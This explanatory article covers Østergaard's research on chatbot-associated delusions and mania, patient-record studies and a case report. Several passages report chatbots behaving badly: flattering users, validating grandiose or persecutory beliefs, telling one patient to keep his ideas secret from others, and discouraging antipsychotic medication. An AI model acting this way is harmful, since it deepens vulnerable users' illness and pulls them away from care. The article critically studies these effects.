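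A user who fully accepts that the correspondent is a program may still wonder how it can answer so well. Østergaard wrote that the inner workings of generative AI "leave ample room for speculation" and paranoia.

He illustrated the risk with statements from imaginary patients. One, with a delusion of persecution, believes that a foreign intelligence agency is using the chatbot to spy on them. Another has a delusion of reference, the belief that ordinary events carry a personal message. This patient believes the wording of several answers shows that the chatbot is writing to them specifically, with a message they are not allowed to pass on. A third, with a delusion of grandeur, has been up all night with the chatbot and now has a hypothesis for cutting carbon emissions that they believe will save the planet. "I have just emailed it to Al Gore," the patient adds, referring to the former American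 vice-president and climate campaigner.

In the spying and secret-message examples, the delusion is about the chatbot. Someone who develops such a belief in 2023 might have believed the same of the television in 1983, so a case of this kind would not show that the chatbot had made anyone ill. In the carbon example, the patient worked out the false idea during a night of conversation with the chatbot. That risk is more specific to chatbots, since a television does not help its viewer elaborate a theory. Østergaard did not draw this distinction, but it affects what a real case could prove.

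All of this was speculation, and Dolan notes that there were no verified cases at the time. Østergaard had a plausible mechanism and long experience of studying delusions, but no estimate of how often the problem might occur and no comparison with similar people who didn't use chatbots. He gave clinicians the modest advice to get to know the technology so that they could recognise symptoms connected with it. This was sensible even if the hypothesis was wrong, because a psychiatrist who has never used a chatbot will struggle to judge which parts of a patient's story about one are true.

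Later accounts have mixed what Østergaard argued in 2023 with what he argued afterwards. The reasons he gave in his 2023 editorial concerned how human and how mysterious chatbots seem. In Dolan's summary of the editorial, however, the danger is greatest when the chatbot "obligingly confirms far-fetched ideas". This is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, and it became central to Østergaard's explanation in 2025. He has since told the technology site Futurism that chatbots have "an inherent tendency to validate the user's beliefs". A developer could reduce the danger he described later by making a chatbot less agreeable, but the program would be just as lifelike and just as hard to understand.

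### Who coined "AI psychosis"?

Østergaard's 2023 editorial proposed a hypothesis about delusions in people prone to psychosis, rather than a name for a condition. Some accounts also credit it with the term "AI psychosis", but the term does not appear in the title or in the passages that set out his argument and the examples above. It caught on in mid-2025, when news outlets began to report cases.

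Østergaard's original wording has held up better than the label "AI psychosis", which *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes as a mostly journalistic term, not a recognized diagnosis. The people in the reported cases typically have delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that often accompany them in psychosis. Some writers therefore propose "AI-associated delusions", which is close to what Østergaard's title asked about. He deserves credit for publishing the idea early, but there is no good evidence that he coined its popular name.

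### A possible use for generative AI

Østergaard next considered a more hopeful question, whether generative artificial intelligence could help people depict hallucinations and delusions and talk about them. He discussed it in *Can generative artificial intelligence facilitate illustration of‐ and communication regarding hallucinations* (2024), a four-page article in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*.

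Such experiences are hard to convey in words. A patient who sees a figure at the foot of the bed could describe it to an image generator, correct the picture until it looked right and show it to a relative or a doctor. The patient would be using the program to explain an experience to another person, whereas the hypothetical patients of 2023 were alone with the chatbot.

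## Editorials, patient records and a case report on chatbots, 2025–2026

Østergaard had no cases to cite when he published his August 2023 editorial. Over the next two years, chatbot users, journalists and above all worried relatives wrote to him about very long conversations in which, as Dolan summarises them, an unusual idea had grown into a false conviction. The editorial's monthly views rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, as news outlets reported such stories.

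These messages were weak evidence, because people who write in response to a warning usually believe it already, and those whose relatives used ChatGPT without harm have little reason to write. But the messages gave Østergaard a reason to return to the subject, which he did in the 2025 editorial *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*.

### Sycophancy, one reply at a time

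In the new editorial, Østergaard explained how sycophancy could feed a delusion. Developers train chatbots partly on feedback from users, and users tend to reward answers that please them. He was concerned about the effect of hundreds of flattering answers on a person prone to psychosis, though a single one would probably do little harm.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that a newsreader seemed to look straight at him, and the chatbot compliments him on how observant he is. The next evening he asks whether the newsreader could have been signalling to him, and the chatbot lists ways a broadcaster might do that. Two weeks later he is asking what the message means. A friend would probably have objected, or at least changed the subject, on the first evening.

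Østergaard linked this process to theories that people with psychosis give too much weight to evidence for a belief and too little to evidence against it. A chatbot that always agrees with them offers plenty of confirmation and no counterevidence.

Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain that there is a causal relationship", but called his opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone had tested it. He asked for three kinds of research. Clinicians should publish case reports, because they can examine a patient in a way that a journalist can't. Researchers should interview people who have had such delusions about how the ideas developed. They should also run experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they use chatbots, including chatbots set to agree more or less readily. Only the experiments could isolate the effect of sycophancy, but they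 could not ethically try to make anyone psychotic, so researchers would have to look for smaller changes, such as greater confidence in an odd belief.

*Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, which Østergaard helps to edit, received the editorial on 24 July 2025 and accepted it two days later, leaving hardly any time for outside review. That would be a serious problem for a study with methods and data to check, but journals often publish their own editors' opinions quickly, so the speed is no reason to distrust the argument. The editorial is still an opinion, and publication in a journal doesn't make it a finding. Kumari and Otermans (2026), in *Chatbot psychosis*, cite it when they write that the hypothesis "appears to have turned into a reality". The cases they then describe come from media reports and personal accounts.

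### Mania and a conversation with ChatGPT

Some of the people in the press reports seemed to be manic as well as deluded. Later in 2025 Østergaard wrote an editorial about mania for *Acta Neuropsychiatrica*, another journal he has helped to edit. He suggested that chatbots might worsen mania mainly by mirroring a manic user's excitement, rather than by reinforcing false beliefs. The effect would be like emotion contagion, the psychological term for people catching moods from one another.

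He proposed four mechanisms. A chatbot could reinforce a user's elated mood and self-esteem, keep pace with racing thoughts and talkativeness, encourage heightened sexual interest, and keep the user awake.

To try this out, he opened a free ChatGPT account and posed as someone who was at least hypomanic (mildly manic). By its third reply, ChatGPT was telling him that he had "absolutely earned that thrill". It followed him from one idea to the next and asked for more. It drafted a suggestive text message to a waitress he claimed to have flirted with during a family dinner, and a sales pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would respond to the planets. He observed that the conversation could have gone on all night, though he did not test the effect on sleep.

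Østergaard then stopped pretending and asked ChatGPT whether it could identify the problem. It accurately listed the risks, including the reinforcement of grandiose thinking, and congratulated him on making his point. He noticed the flattery, and wondered whether chatbots could check their own conversations in this way without being prompted and adjust their tone.

He acknowledged that this was one conversation, which he had started to prove a point, and that he might have led the chatbot on, but he still thought its replies were probably typical. Østergaard was also well, so his test showed what a manic person might read on the screen but not how reading it would affect their mood.

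Larger tests have since supported him on how chatbots respond. Researchers ran 810 simulated conversations between nine chatbots and 30 invented users, whose vulnerabilities included mania and psychosis. The chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. Another team gave ChatGPT prompts with psychotic content, and every version tested gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers too often, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*. Because the users in the 810 conversations were simulated, the effect on patients remained unknown.

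Without waiting for that answer, Østergaard advised people with a psychotic or bipolar disorder, or a family history of severe mental illness, to be very careful with chatbots. He asked psychiatric services to share this advice with patients and relatives. He also wanted governments to require that chatbots pass "psychological safety tests" before release. He did not specify what a chatbot would have to do to pass, but such a test could plausibly use simulated conversations like the 810 above.

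### Chatbots in the notes of 54,000 patients

In early 2026 Østergaard published his first patient data on the question, with his Aarhus colleagues Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings in more than 10 million clinical notes on everyone who had contact with the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. Petrova (2026) points out in *AI and mental health* that they got the misspellings by asking ChatGPT how people get its name wrong.

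The search found 181 notes. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read all of them and judged whether chatbot use might have contributed to a patient's symptoms. They settled doubtful cases by discussion.

| Group | Patients |
|---|---|
| All patients in the period | 53,974 |
| At least one note mentioning a chatbot | 126 |
| Notes compatible with harm | 38 |
| – mainly delusions | 11 |
| – mainly suicidality or self-harm | 6 |
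| – mainly an eating disorder | 5 |
| – other problems, including mania, obsessions and anxiety | 16 |
| Apparently constructive use for mental health | 32 |
| Help with practical tasks | 20 |

The constructive uses included learning about symptoms, informal talk therapy and company for lonely patients. The researchers defined harm broadly, counting patients who had asked a chatbot about suicide methods, used one to restrict calories or had delusions about the chatbot itself. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual cases, so readers can't judge how strong the connection between chatbot use and harm was in any of the 38.

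Those 38 patients are about 7 in every 10,000, but this is not the rate at which chatbots harm psychiatric patients. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and ChatGPT was the only brand name in the search. The 53,974 also include an unknown number of people who never used a chatbot. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". The notes almost certainly miss a great deal of chatbot use, and probably some harm. But the 38 are possible cases, and closer examination might rule some out. The number of notes mentioning chatbots rose over time, but he accepted that growing awareness among staff explained part of the increase.

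The study can't establish a cause either, as the researchers themselves noted. A patient may turn to a chatbot more often because their delusions are getting worse, and nobody knows how the same patients would have fared without one. Østergaard nevertheless concluded that "we now know enough to say" that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and called for central regulation in place of companies' own judgement.

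That is a reasonable precaution for patients. Østergaard set a higher standard for benefits and wanted controlled trials before anyone relied on chatbots for therapy. The evidence of harm would not meet that standard, but doctors commonly warn of a possible danger on weaker evidence than they need to recommend a treatment.

### A first episode and its chat log

Clinical notes rarely record what a chatbot wrote. In August 2026 Østergaard and a patient's treating psychiatrist posted a preprint about a case for which they had the patient's full conversation with a chatbot. The patient consented to publication and commented on the manuscript.

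The patient was a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use. He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks and for his master's thesis. About three months before he was admitted to hospital, he uploaded roughly 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer made him feel that the program knew him, and he began writing to it much more.

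Within weeks he believed that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT validated these ideas, connected them with events in the news and encouraged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. The log contained no sign that ChatGPT had flagged his condition as a concern.

His family brought him to hospital, where he agreed to be admitted. He then became agitated and wanted to leave, so staff detained him and gave him a sedative injection against his will. He went home on the fifth day with a prescription for olanzapine, which he never took. Three weeks later his delusions had gone, and seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

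The patient had mentioned ChatGPT on arrival, but nobody followed up. His psychiatrist read the chat log only months later, after the patient had seen a newspaper article about chatbot delusions and contacted its author. Doctors had been considering both a short-lived psychotic disorder and mania, and they settled on a manic episode with psychotic symptoms because of the grandiosity in the conversations. This is a good reason to ask patients about chatbots, even if the chatbot did not cause the illness.

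The patient is sure that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. The psychiatrists write that they "fully agree", but concede that they can't know what would have happened otherwise. They base this view on the order of events, the content of the chat log and the absence of the usual explanations, such as drugs or earlier illness.

The man's episode may have had other causes. He was under considerable strain from his thesis, serious illness in his family and an injury that stopped him from exercising. It could also have been a first episode of bipolar disorder, which often begins in early adulthood, and seven months is too short a time to rule out a second. His recovery is also hard to interpret, because he kept writing to ChatGPT in hospital while his symptoms appeared to ease. He later admitted that he had still been psychotic at discharge and had known what to say to be released.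 The case report does not state when he stopped the conversations, so it can't show whether his delusions faded because the flattery stopped.

The case also fits only part of Østergaard's account of mania. The log contains plenty of encouragement for an elated mood, but the man reported no increase in sexual interest, and his smartwatch recorded about eight hours' sleep a night. His family, however, remembered him sleeping less than usual early in the episode.

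### Cause, amplifier or coincidence

Other psychiatrists doubt that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who was not already vulnerable. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had never been psychotic before, but she had depression, took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and had hardly slept. Pierre and colleagues suggest that the apparently healthy people in press reports may have had similar risk factors that nobody had looked for. They write that if chatbots only reinforce existing delusions, the role of chatbots may be "more coincidental than causal". The woman's second episode, which developed largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, supports this view.

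Pierre and his colleagues still concluded from the logs of her first episode that the chatbot had helped the delusions to form and was not merely their subject. The Danish case partly addresses their doubts, because doctors took a careful history and found much less to explain the illness, though they could have missed something.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that the illness comes first. On this view, a vulnerable person starts using a chatbot intensively, and the chatbot then makes the illness worse. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, treat chatbots as a new source of stress that may push a vulnerable person past their limit, though they make no causal claim. Their model is compatible with Østergaard's view, because a chatbot could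 be one of several necessary causes. The disagreement is then about how vulnerable a person must be for a chatbot to have this effect, which a case report can't measure.

A chatbot can also harm a patient without causing the illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. Shah and Morrin considered the drugs the more likely cause and any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. But ChatGPT had discouraged him from taking olanzapine, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug in the emergency department.

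The largest set of records so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Researchers searched for AI-related words in the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there since December 2022. Three raters then read the notes of the patients with psychosis. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that they classified 28 people, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using it, and the researchers counted them separately.

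Of the 28 chatbot users, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis. The raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of cases and was only the subject of the delusion in 21%, so it could have set off new symptoms in at most four people. The share of first episodes is weak evidence that chatbots make healthy people ill, because a first episode often builds up over weeks or months before anyone sees a doctor. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which would explain why they turn to a chatbot.

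Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. Østergaard's mechanism predicts this, but ChatGPT was also gaining users and doctors were becoming more alert to the problem. The study covered one hospital system, used an unvalidated rating system and, like the Danish study, relied on what clinicians happened to write down. Its rate of 0.013% is therefore no more reliable than the Danish figure.

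The first-episode cases show a gap in Østergaard's advice to patients. Warnings from psychiatric services reach people who already have a diagnosis, so they would not have reached the man in Østergaard's case report. Safer chatbots would protect people with and without a diagnosis, so his proposal to test chatbots before release is more important than his advice to patients.

### The letter on "cognitive debt"

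In a January 2026 letter to *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, Østergaard replied to Soichiro Matsubara, a professor who had warned that chatbots might weaken young doctors' writing and their relationships with mentors. According to Dolan (2026), in *The scientist who predicted AI psychosis has issued another dire warning*, Østergaard agreed but was more worried about reasoning. He saw little harm in having a chatbot correct grammar. But companies now sell models that work through problems and plan projects, and he warned that a young scientist who hands over that work may never learn to do it. He called the accumulated loss "cognitive debt".

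He argued that scientific reasoning "is not an inborn ability" and that people learn it through upbringing, education and practice. His example, which Wilkins quotes in *The Scientist Who Predicted AI Psychosis Has a Grim Forecast*, was Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Østergaard doubted that even they would necessarily have achieved as much if they had had today's chatbots since primary school. Nobody can test that claim, and a gifted child might equally learn faster with a chatbot.

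His main empirical evidence was a study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had trouble recalling what they had just written. They also remained less engaged when they later wrote without it. This last result matters most to Østergaard's argument, because people can be expected to do less work while a program is helping them. It is also the least certain result, since only 18 of the 54 participants took part in the final session, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026), Stanković, Hirche and colleagues argue for a more conservative interpretation of the study.

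Østergaard also mentioned a Danish pupil expelled from school after using ChatGPT for about 150 assignments. The case shows how much schoolwork a pupil can hand over, but not what the pupil could no longer do as a result. Finally, he cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's concern that AI could threaten humanity's existence within decades. Østergaard argued that people who depend on AI for their reasoning would be poorly placed to keep it under control.

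Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) consider the worry that relying on AI erodes particular skills to be well grounded. They find it less clear that it erodes basic cognitive abilities, which have proved hard to change even with deliberate training. The loss of skills would be enough to support Østergaard's argument about scientists, since he regards scientific reasoning as a skill that people learn through practice.
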